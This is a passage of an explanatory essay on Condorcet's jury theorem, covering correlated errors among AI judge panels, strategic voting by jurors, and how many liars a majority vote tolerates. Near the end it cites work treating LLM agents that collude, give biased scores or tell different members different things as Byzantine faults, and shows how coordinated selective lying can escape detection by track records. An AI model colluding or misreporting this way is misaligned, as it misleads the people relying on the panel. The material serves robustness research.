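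Under these premises, a larger panel is still more reliable than a smaller one. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the facts favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither answer. This limit is below 1 unless members are above chance in every case.

Suppose the evidence is misleading in one case out of five. Each member is right 30% of the time in those cases and 70% of the time in the rest, for an average competence of 0.62. The table compares this panel with one whose members have the same average competence but are fully independent.

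| Members | Fully independent, *c* = 0.62 | Shared evidence, misleading in one case out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The two panels are almost equally accurate when they have three members, so someone who had seen only small panels might not notice the difference. By 101 members, the panel with shared evidence is almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so adding more members would not improve its accuracy.

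This changes the case for letting members talk to each other. Discussion looks harmful under the original theorem because it makes votes more alike. The new theorem treats it as another common cause to hold fixed, and it may raise competence by giving every member more of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that discussion can also spread misleading evidence or give a bad opinion leader more influence.

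Adding members keeps helping if each brings new evidence. If ten doctors all read the same scan, any flaw in it can mislead them all, but they can correct one another if each runs a separate test. Even then, something unusual about the patient's body could spoil all ten tests, so the panel's accuracy may still have a limit.

### Nine AI judges

Researchers can use panels of AI models to measure how much sincere advisors' votes depend on one another. Developers often have language models judge the work of other models, and some take the majority vote of several judges. In the studies that follow, researchers knew the correct answers and asked each model separately. The models had no evident reason to lie, so it seems fair to treat their false answers as sincere errors, although nobody checked what the models believed.

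In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error patterns as the real ones but votes drawn independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time.

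Kohli summarised the dependence as an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if all the judges err on the same questions. Kohli measured a *φ* of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.18, votes. Adding judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the formula cannot exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

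The simulation already held some common causes fixed, namely the correct answer for each pair and the pair's difficulty, estimated from how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% when Kohli measured it more finely. In Dietrich's terms, some common causes were still varying. Similar training data is an obvious candidate. Another is difficulty that human disagreement doesn't capture, since a pair that is easy for people may be hard for every model. The experiment can't identify the cause.

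Using models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for models from the same developer. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

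Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on such tasks. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it is rougher than the figure for the models. If it is about right, human votes are also far from independent, but less so than the models' votes.

### What unanimity is worth

Correlated errors make unanimous votes less reliable than they seem. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong, an error rate of 9.1%. Kohli estimated that the rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Unanimous answers were still much more accurate than the rest, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where its members disagreed.

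Some disagreement is normal in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisors would visibly disagree. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisors dissent in about 61% of votes. A client who sees this dissent might wrongly conclude that the panel has failed.

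The size of the majority matters. If 14 independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. Sasahara and colleagues also suggest comparing how much a panel disagrees with how much independent members of the same accuracy would be expected to disagree. If the panel disagrees much less, and easy questions or differences in ability don't explain it, its members' errors are probably correlated.

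### Why better weights did not close the gap

The log-odds weights that are best for independent advisors don't account for shared errors. Kohli tried several alternatives to a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers to some of the questions, raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across four sets of questions, neither method closed more than about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which took the correlations into account, closed 21% of the gap on one set but did worse than a plain majority on another.

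When nearly all the judges make the same mistake, weighting their votes differently can do little to recover the right answer, but their reasoning may contain more useful information. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had several small language models write out their reasoning, found where they diverged, and asked another model which branch had better support. On average, this method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right.

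Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, changed the number of votes needed for approval instead of the weights. If approving a faulty program is worse than rejecting a good one, a panel of seven might require five or six approvals instead of four. Choosing the number based on how bad each kind of error is, while treating the judges as independent, reduced average losses from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for correlations reduced them only to 50.77. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first step, which doesn't require measuring correlation.

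### An infinite panel that is still wrong

Li and Hai also worked out how much error would remain if a panel could grow without limit. In their model, a single random number *W* represents everything about a case that affects all the members, and a high *W* means a misleading case. Each member also has private noise *ε*ᵢ. Both come from a standard normal distribution, and they combine into a score:

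√*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε*ᵢ

A member is right if their score falls below a cutoff. Li and Hai set the cutoff at Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, so each member is right with probability *p*. The latent correlation, *ρ*, determines how much of the score the members share.

In a very large panel the private noise averages out, so the majority is wrong exactly when √*ρ* *W* is above the cutoff. The probability of this is

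Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*)

For members who are right 80% of the time, the cutoff is 0.84. With a *ρ* of 0.6, the majority is wrong whenever *W* exceeds 0.84/0.775, or 1.09, which happens about 14% of the time. One member alone is wrong 20% of the time, so adding an unlimited number of colleagues lowers the error rate by less than a third. This is a special case of the competence-sensitive theorem, with *W* as the shared facts.

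A *ρ* of 0.6 is realistic for current models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a common misconception. Among models with publicly available weights, those from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items whose correct answer was yes and 0.60 on items whose correct answer was no. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their errors, which is close to Kohli's 0.39.

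The correlations vary a lot around the average. Over the middle 90% of those that Li and Hai measured, an infinite panel whose members are each right 80% of the time would be wrong about 4% to 18% of the time. The formula also assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, which real models are not, so the 14% is more an illustration than a forecast.

Asking one model the same question several times helped least. The median latent correlation between repeated answers was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced the losses.

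### Independence without accuracy

A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with leading commercial ones. Each model had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a known correct choice.

| Panel | Members | Average accuracy of a member | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
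|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.66 | 2.77 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.933 |
| Six commercial and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.78 | 3.83 | 0.915 |

Although the three leading models come from different companies, all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. They were worth only 1.41 effective votes, about half as many as the five small models, but their majority was far more accurate because each leading model was far more accurate on its own. Adding weaker models with different weaknesses gave the mixed panel the most effective votes but did not make it the most accurate.

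The effective number measures only how much the members' errors overlap, so it has to be read together with their accuracy. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) also criticizes the number for averaging over all questions, because one more vote can change the result only on questions where the panel is almost evenly split.

### When one advisor beats the vote

If a panel's members make mostly the same errors, a client may do just as well with its best member. *SLMJury (2026)* tested small language models as judges, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In the paper's other tests, the best judge beat the panel, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%.

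In the largest panel of this kind, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, each with four options (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

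Manrique and colleagues attribute the panel's poor result to these shared errors. Unequal competence probably contributed too, since the models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and the weakest model's vote counted as much as the strongest's. The panel still did better than its members' average of about 75%, so someone choosing a model without knowing which was best would have done better to follow the majority. The same is true of Kohli's main test, where the average judge scored 67.5% and the panel 72.0%.

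At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 random guesses among the four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

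## Can a panel find the truth if its members do not say what they believe?

The people and AI models on the panels discussed so far had no evident reason to vote against their beliefs. Condorcet's theorem doesn't require members to vote as they believe, and a panel can even become more accurate when one member votes against her belief. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that members who all want the right decision may have good reason to do this.

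### The juror who always votes guilty

Suppose three jurors decide a case by majority vote. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the jurors think convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Each juror gets a private piece of evidence, which economists call a signal. The signal points to guilt with probability 0.6 if the defendant is guilty, and to innocence with probability 0.9 if the defendant is innocent. The signals are independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence.

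A juror who considers only her own signal should believe what it points to. After an innocent signal, for example, the probability of guilt is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If all three jurors vote for what they believe, the jury is right 81.0% of the time.

Now suppose one juror thinks about when her vote matters. It matters only if the other two disagree, because otherwise they have already settled the verdict. They disagree 48% of the time when the defendant is guilty (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 18% of the time when the defendant is innocent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so disagreement is evidence of guilt. If her signal points to innocence, the weight for guilt is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 and the weight for innocence is 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162. Guilt is then 54% likely, so she should still vote guilty. A guilty signal would make guilt even more likely, so she should vote guilty whatever her signal.

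| How the jury decides | Convicts if guilty | Acquits if innocent | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three vote for what they believe | 64.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% |
| One always votes guilty, two vote for what they believe | 84.0% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Two always vote guilty | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| One guilty vote is enough to convict, and all vote for what they believe | 93.6% | 72.9% | 83.3% |

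The juror who always votes guilty has a competence of 0.75, but her votes are right only half the time. Her honesty is 0.35, because her vote matches her belief only when her signal points to guilt. The jury still does better when she votes this way. A guilty signal is six times as likely to come from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one, while an innocent signal is only 2.25 times as likely to come from an innocent defendant as from a guilty one. One guilty signal therefore slightly outweighs two innocent ones, and majority rule gives it too little weight. Her constant guilty vote helps because the jury then needs only one more to convict.

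By the definitions used here, her guilty vote after an innocent signal is a strategic misreport, and it would mislead anyone who read it as her opinion of the evidence. One could still defend it as an honest answer to a different question, since it matches what she would believe if she learned that the other two disagreed.

The benefit also depends on only one juror always voting guilty. Once she does, a second juror's vote matters only if the third votes innocent. If the second juror's signal also points to innocence, guilt is only 16% likely, so he should vote for what he believes. This arrangement is an equilibrium because no juror can make the jury more accurate by changing only their own vote. But jurors who can't talk beforehand have no way to choose who will always vote guilty. If all three have to follow the same rule, their best option is to vote guilty after about 2% of innocent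 signals, which raises the jury's accuracy from 81.0% to only 81.05%.

### Larger panels

Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, worked out exactly when a member who wants the right decision should vote sincerely. Let *q*_G be the probability that a guilty defendant produces a guilty signal, and *q*_I the probability that an innocent defendant produces an innocent one. Suppose that a juror has an innocent signal, the other 2*m* jurors vote sincerely, and their votes are tied. When guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the odds of innocence are

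[*q*_I / (1 − *q*_G)] × [*q*_I(1 − *q*_I) / (*q*_G(1 − *q*_G))]^*m*

For the jury of three, *m* is 1 and the odds of innocence are 2.25 × 0.375, or 0.84, so guilt is more likely. Every further pair of jurors multiplies the odds by 0.375. In a jury of 101, a tie among the other 100 would make guilt nearly a billion trillion times as likely as innocence, whatever the last juror's own evidence was.

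Such a tie happens about 1% of the time if the defendant is guilty and practically never if the defendant is innocent. Sincere voting already makes this jury right about 99% of the time, so a single juror can hardly improve on it. But if every juror followed her reasoning, the jury would convict everyone.

If the two kinds of signal are equally reliable, the second bracket equals 1 and a tie is no evidence either way. Sincere voting is then an equilibrium under majority rule, however large the panel. But Laslier and Weibull proved that with any difference in reliability, sincere voting is no longer an equilibrium once the panel is large enough.

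They also extended a result of Austen-Smith and Banks, proving that when members have the same aims and prior beliefs, sincere voting is an equilibrium if and only if the panel uses the best possible voting threshold. In the jury of three, the best threshold is a single guilty vote. If the court adopted it, no juror would have a reason to misreport, and the jury would be right 83.3% of the time.

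Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, give another reason not to worry much about large panels. They ask whether any group of voters could gain by changing its votes together. If all voters have the same aim and sincere voting almost always gives the right answer, no group can gain much. Sincere voting is therefore approximately stable against coordinated changes, even though a lone voter might calculate that an insincere vote is better.

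### Some equilibrium does at least as well as sincerity

In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan gave a general argument that Condorcet's conclusion can hold even when members vote strategically. Of all the ways the members could vote, including dishonest ones, at least one makes the panel as accurate as possible. Because the members all want the panel to be accurate, one of them could gain by changing her vote only if the change made the panel even more accurate, which is impossible. The most accurate way of voting is therefore an equilibrium.

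The best equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting, because sincere voting is one of the options. If the accuracy of sincere voting approaches 1 as the panel grows, so does that of the best equilibrium. For the jury of three under majority rule, exactly one juror always votes guilty in the best equilibrium.

McLennan's argument doesn't guarantee that the members will find this equilibrium. Laslier and Weibull point out that there are many uninformative ones. For instance, if all three jurors always vote guilty, the jury is right only half the time. Even jurors who all want the right answer have no reason to switch, because none of them can change the verdict alone.

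### Unanimous juries

The voting rule can also give every member a reason to misreport. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed juries that convict only if every member votes guilty and otherwise acquit, a rule that seems to protect innocent defendants. Acemoglu explains the model in *Voting and Information Aggregation* (2017). A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty, which would be strong evidence of guilt if they were sincere.

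Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and that the two errors are equally bad. In a jury of six, a juror with an innocent signal imagines that the other five have guilty signals. The odds of guilt would then be about 30 to 1, so she votes guilty. But if everyone always did this, five guilty votes would not be evidence of guilt. In the equilibrium Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied, jurors with a guilty signal vote guilty, and those with an innocent signal vote guilty just often enough to make the two choices equally good.

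| Jurors | Probability of voting guilty after an innocent signal | Innocent defendants convicted if jurors are sincere | Innocent defendants convicted in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.07% | 19% |
| 12 | 82% | 0.00005% | 21% |

As the jury grows, the rate of wrongful conviction approaches about 23%. The jury also acquits nearly half of guilty defendants, whatever its size. A jury of six that needed only four guilty votes could vote sincerely in equilibrium, and it would convict about 7% of innocent defendants and acquit about 26% of guilty ones. The jurors' shared aim is not enough to make a jury accurate under a unanimity rule. McLennan's argument still applies, but it guarantees only the best result the rule allows.

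### Do people vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (1997), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these predictions in the laboratory. Their version of the trial used two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, and the other with three red and seven blue. Each member of a group of three or six privately saw one ball from a jar chosen at random, so the signal was right 70% of the time. The group then voted on which jar it was. Some groups decided by majority, while others had to be unanimous to choose the jar that stood for guilt. In some sessions the members held a straw poll before voting.

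When groups decided by unanimity and took no straw poll, members with an innocent signal voted guilty, against their own evidence, about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The equilibrium predictions were 31% and 65%, so the rate rose with group size much less than predicted.

Contrary to the theory, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The gap between 48% and 65% helps explain this, because small differences in individual votes have a large effect when six people must agree. If members vote guilty after 65% of innocent signals, a group of six convicts 19% of innocent defendants. At 48%, it convicts fewer than 7%. Under unanimity, a single stray innocent vote is also enough to acquit, whereas under majority rule a stray guilty vote can help to convict. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the votes and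 the verdicts with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, especially when the consequences are small, and expect others to do the same.

Unlike real jurors, the subjects in this experiment knew the exact odds. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, therefore gave their subjects no explicit probabilities and compared their votes under majority and unanimity rule. The subjects still seemed to vote strategically. The theory also predicts the same result whether jurors vote all at once or in turn, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved quite differently in the two cases.

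These results don't show that people consciously make the calculation. Acemoglu asks whether it is realistic to assume that voters are "hyper rational". He also notes that if people voted only for the chance of being pivotal, even slight effort or expense would keep almost everyone at home, so the theory can't explain turnout of even 20% or 30% in large elections. Pivotal reasoning seems more plausible in a small committee, where each member has a fair chance of deciding the outcome.

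### What changes when members can talk

The unanimity result assumes that jurors don't talk to each other and that the jury acquits if a single juror dissents. Real jurors deliberate, and a divided jury can lead to a mistrial. Peter Coughlan added each of these features to the model in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997). He found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and in those cases unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

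Talking before the vote helps because it lets jurors pool their evidence. If the three jurors in the first example honestly reveal their signals in a straw poll, they all have the same evidence and can convict whenever at least one signal points to guilt. They are then right 83.3% of the time, and no one has to go against what they believe in the final vote. A juror whose own signal pointed to innocence may vote guilty, but only because the poll has changed her mind.

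Laslier and Weibull proved that honesty in the straw poll is an equilibrium only if the members agree on how much evidence they need. Suppose two of three jurors would convict on one guilty signal, while the third is so worried about convicting an innocent person that he wants three. If the other two report honestly and either has a guilty signal, they will convict whatever he says. His report matters only if neither of them has one, and in that case he wants an acquittal even if his own signal points to guilt. He therefore always reports an innocent signal. All three jurors want the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted, but he lies because they disagree about how bad each kind of error is.

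Feddersen also told Chen (2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*) that he doubted unanimity encourages discussion as much as some people thought. He was then studying how ethically minded voters would change models of deliberation.

### Members who would rather be sincere

Some people dislike voting against their beliefs even when doing so would help the committee reach the right decision. Laslier and Weibull added a small preference for sincerity to their model and found that sincere voting becomes the only equilibrium once the committee is large enough. As the committee grows, one vote is less likely to change the outcome, so eventually even a faint dislike of misreporting outweighs the expected benefit of an insincere vote. This holds even if the preference weakens in larger committees, as long as it doesn't disappear too quickly. In a small committee, a member may still vote insincerely to help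 get the right result.

Concern for reputation can have the same effect. Some central banks, including the Bank of England, publish each board member's vote. A member who expects outsiders to check that vote against later events has a reason to choose the option their own evidence supports.

A committee can also encourage sincerity by occasionally letting one randomly drawn ballot decide. A member whose ballot might be drawn wants it to show the decision she would make alone. In a large committee the chance of a random draw can be tiny, so it barely reduces accuracy. In the jury of three the chance would have to be just over 15%, and accuracy would fall to 80.1%. The jury can reach 82.5% with one insincere member, so someone who cares only about the verdict should not insist on sincere votes from this jury.

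### Cancelling out partisan votes

Members can also help by offsetting the votes of people who will never change their minds. Suppose a town must choose between plans A and B. Whatever the facts are, ten residents will vote for A and seven for B. One of the remaining four knows which plan is better, and the other three think there is a 60% chance that A is better.

If those three vote for A, it wins by at least 13–8, and the town chooses the better plan 60% of the time. If they abstain, A still wins by at least 10–8. But if all three vote for B, they cancel A's extra support, and the informed resident's vote decides the result. The town then always chooses the better plan, even though three people voted for the one they thought was probably worse.

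Real voters rarely know exactly how many partisans and informed voters there are, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1996 model of the "swing voter's curse" treats both numbers as random. Poorly informed voters then abstain or sometimes vote for the side with fewer partisans, and in a large election the better choice still wins with probability close to 1. Acemoglu reports that subjects in laboratory experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey both abstained and voted to offset partisans. They offset partisans more when the imbalance was greater, as the theory predicts.

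### When members vote for their own interests

So far the members who can change their votes have wanted the same thing. The political scientist Nicholas Miller showed in 1986 that the majority can also succeed when voters have conflicting interests. Jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct by some external standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In Miller's case, the standard is what most voters would choose if they were fully informed.

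Suppose 60% of voters would benefit from option A and 40% from option B, and each voter picks the option they think benefits them, judging correctly 60% of the time. A can then expect votes from 60% of those it would benefit and 40% of the rest, which is 52% of all votes (0.36 + 0.16). Even if no voter cares about the majority's interest, A wins about 90% of the time with 1,001 voters and is practically certain to win with 10,001.

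The result depends on how well informed each group is. If the minority recognised its interest 90% of the time and the majority still did so only 60% of the time, A's expected share would drop to 40%, and a large electorate would almost always choose B.

Odora (2024) observes in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* that Miller assumed sincere voting, meaning that all voters choose what seems best for them on their own evidence. Deng and colleagues show what can happen if the minority coordinates instead. In their example, a community votes on a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Landlords want higher rents and tenants want lower ones.

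Suppose 75% of residents are landlords, each resident has a 60% chance of guessing correctly whether a tax would raise or lower rents, and the tax would lower them. If everyone votes on their own guess, about 55% vote against the tax, which is what the landlords would want if they knew the facts. But if the tenants all vote for it regardless of their guesses, only 45% of residents vote against it, and it passes. If the tax would instead raise rents, this tactic doesn't hurt the tenants, because the landlords would have passed the tax anyway. If the landlords respond by voting against the tax more often, the tenants can switch to voting against it too.

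With guesses this accurate, the landlords are safe only if they make up more than five-sixths of the community, because then the 60% of them who guess correctly are a majority of the whole community. Deng and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that below it, majority voting has no equilibrium that is stable against coordinated groups. A better voting procedure can sometimes lower the threshold, but when the two sides are too close in size, no procedure that meets some mild conditions can reliably produce the informed majority's choice.

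Odora considers voters whose interests conflict only some of the time. Two candidates differ in ability and ideology. If one is much more able, everyone prefers that candidate, and otherwise voters prefer the one whose ideology they share. If everyone voted on their evidence about ability, a tie would suggest that the candidates were about equally able. A voter who imagines being pivotal would then vote by ideology and ignore the evidence, so the reasoning that improved the jury's verdict makes this one worse. In large elections, voters in Odora's model vote almost entirely by ideology. If the chance that voters disagree is at least one in three, the majority does not reliably choose the abler candidate even when the difference in ability is large. When ideologies are evenly divided, each candidate is equally likely to win.

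The jury benefited because the insincere juror wanted the right verdict and voted accordingly. A juror bribed to convict would cast the same votes, and the jury would still be right 82.5% of the time, but only by luck. If she were bribed to acquit, the jury would be right only 67.5% of the time. Miller's voters need not share an aim, but they succeed when the majority gets what it wants. If equal numbers of equally well-informed landlords and tenants voted on the housing tax, no one could learn anything from the result about whether the tax would lower rents, because the same evidence would lead the two groups to vote in opposite ways.

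## What happens to a majority vote when some advisors lie?

The juror who always voted guilty misreported her belief to help the jury. An adversary is a panel member who chooses reports to make the panel's decision wrong. The simplest kind is a constant liar, who always votes for the opposite of what they believe.

Condorcet's formula accounts for lying members only if someone adds them to it. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes with juries on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly), defines an honest juror as one who votes their belief instead of taking a bribe. It applies the formula only to honest jurors, which gives the accuracy of a jury that nobody has bribed. To find the accuracy of any other jury, one has to count the liars' votes too.

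### How many liars a large panel can tolerate

Suppose a fraction *f* of a panel are constant liars with competence *c*′, and the rest are honest members with competence *c*. An honest member's vote is right with probability *c*. A liar's vote is right only when the liar's belief is wrong, which has probability 1 − *c*′. The average vote is therefore right with probability

(1 − *f*)*c* + *f*(1 − *c*′)

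Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, prove that a large panel of independent voters is almost certain to be right if their average accuracy stays above 1/2 by some fixed amount. The result takes no account of beliefs, so it also covers liars. Requiring the average to exceed 1/2, then doubling and subtracting 1, gives

(1 − *f*)(2*c* − 1) > *f*(2*c*′ − 1)

A large panel is almost certain to choose the wrong answer if the liars' expected lead for that answer is larger than the honest members' expected lead for the right one, with both leads measured as shares of the whole panel.

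When the liars are as likely as the honest members to know the answer, *c*′ equals *c* and the condition is that *f* is below 1/2. When the liars always know the answer, *c*′ is 1 and *f* must be below 1 − 1/(2*c*).

| Competence of honest members | Limit if liars are equally competent | Limit if liars are right 90% of the time | Limit if liars always know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
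| 0.60 | 50% | 20% | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 44.4% |

An honest majority does not guarantee the right answer when honest members make mistakes. If a panel of 100 has 80 honest members with a competence of 0.6 and 20 liars who know the answer, about 48 of the honest members will vote for the right answer and 32 for the wrong one. The liars will all vote for the wrong answer, which will win with about 52 votes. Honest mistakes account for more of those votes than lies do, but without the liars the right answer would have won by about 48 to 32.

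Competence makes a liar more harmful. A liar whose beliefs are no better than coin tosses adds only noise, and one who is usually mistaken helps the panel. When honest members and liars all have a competence of 0.6, the panel can tolerate a share of liars up to a half. If the liars learn the answer to every question, that limit falls to a sixth.

The limit is higher when there are many possible answers and honest mistakes scatter among them. If the liars all back the same false answer, few honest mistakes add to its votes. The right answer wins if (1 − *f*)*c* exceeds *f*, so *f* must be below *c*/(1 + *c*), or 37.5% for a *c* of 0.6. But real advisors may make the same mistakes, as the language models tested on Colombian law did. If the liars back the most common mistake, the limit is close to the one for yes-or-no questions.

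### Two bad members out of eleven

Engineers who build systems from many computers classify faults by what the faulty part does. It may add random noise, or it may crash and stop responding. In the most general case, called a Byzantine fault, it may do anything at all. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Advisors on a panel can fail in the same ways. The table shows a panel of 11 in which nine members are honest and everyone has a competence of 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

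| What the other two members do | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 0.75 |
| Do not vote (crash) | 0.73 |
| Vote at random (noise) | 0.71 |
| Vote against their own beliefs | 0.67 |
| See the other nine votes and oppose the majority of them | 0.65 |
| Know the answer and vote against it | 0.48 |

The last row shows the most harm two members can do in a majority vote, because a vote for the right answer never hurts. With the two informed liars, at least six of the nine honest members have to vote for the right answer for the majority to be right, which happens slightly less than half the time.

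Two out of 11 is 18%, just above the limit of a sixth, so enlarging the panel while keeping the same share of liars makes the majority less likely to be right. With 18 informed liars among 101 members, the majority is right 44% of the time. With only two liars among the 101, it is right about 96% of the time. A larger panel helps against someone who can bribe a fixed number of members, but not against someone who can bribe a fixed share.

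In a small panel, the members' average accuracy doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Arrhenius and Markström describe three members whose accuracy averages 70%. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the majority is always right, because the first two form a majority on their own.

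### Why the worst case needs no motive

Someone who plans for Byzantine faults assumes only a maximum number of bad members. If a panel would still be right when any two members voted wrongly, it doesn't matter whether those two took a bribe or misread the evidence. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) counts very poor answers, biased scoring, silence, collusion and telling different members different things as Byzantine behavior. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes sincere error, dividing Byzantine members into faulty ones, who follow the rules but get the answer wrong, and adversarial ones, who don't follow the rules. It assumes that the other members can't tell the two apart.

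Treating every advisor who is wrong as an adversary who might coordinate with others is too pessimistic. In a panel whose members each have a competence of 0.6, several will usually be wrong on any given question. We would then conclude that the panel is nearly useless, although a large honest panel of this kind is very accurate. The tolerance inequality gives a better answer because it treats honest mistakes as random and makes worst-case assumptions only about the liars.

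Motive also matters once members can talk, because faulty members may correct themselves after hearing from others, but an adversary won't. Lee and colleagues therefore call faulty members "temporary" Byzantine members.

Computer scientists often cite another limit, that a system can tolerate bad members only if they make up less than a third of the total. The standard version applies to members who must reach agreement by exchanging messages, where a traitor can tell one member "attack" and another "retreat". A traitor can't do this in an ordinary vote, where a trusted person counts one ballot from each member. The limit also concerns only whether honest members can agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

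### Lying only on chosen cases

So far the liars have lied on every question, which makes them easy to catch if anyone checks their answers. Members who coordinate can do better by agreeing to misreport on a few cases and answer honestly on the rest.

Suppose 11 engineers vote on whether 1,000 buildings are safe. On 980 of them, each engineer is right 90% of the time. The other 20 are unsafe, but their developer has hidden the flaws, so an honest engineer recognises the danger only 60% of the time. The developer has told two engineers about the flaws and paid them to vote "safe".

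The two corrupt engineers are right on 88.2% of the buildings, and the honest ones on 89.4%. Over 1,000 buildings, luck typically moves an engineer's score by about one percentage point, so nobody could pick out the corrupt ones from their scores. The panel's accuracy falls from 99.5% to 98.9%, but it now approves about 10 of the 20 unsafe buildings instead of about 5. If five engineers were corrupt, the panel would catch an unsafe building of this kind less than 5% of the time, and each corrupt engineer would still score 88.2%.

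The scheme leaves average competence high, but conditional competence fails on these 20 buildings, where the average vote is right only 49% of the time. The scheme works best on hard cases, because fewer liars are needed to swing the vote. If the honest engineers were right 90% of the time, the two conspirators would hardly affect the result.

No calculation that uses only the votes and the correct answers can distinguish conspirators from honest members who make the same mistakes. Any pattern of lies could also be a pattern of sincere errors, because the votes would be identical if each liar believed what they said. For example, two honest engineers who learned from the same textbook might overlook the same hidden flaw in the same 20 buildings. A calculation can show that two members' errors are correlated, which is enough reason to give their joint opinion less weight, but finding the cause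 requires other evidence.

Weights based on track records can miss selective lying too. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) studied panels of three language models that discussed a question for three rounds. Their method ignores the arguments and counts which answers each model proposed, challenged or conceded. It then weights each model by its reliability on questions with known answers, using the log-odds weights that are best for independent voters.

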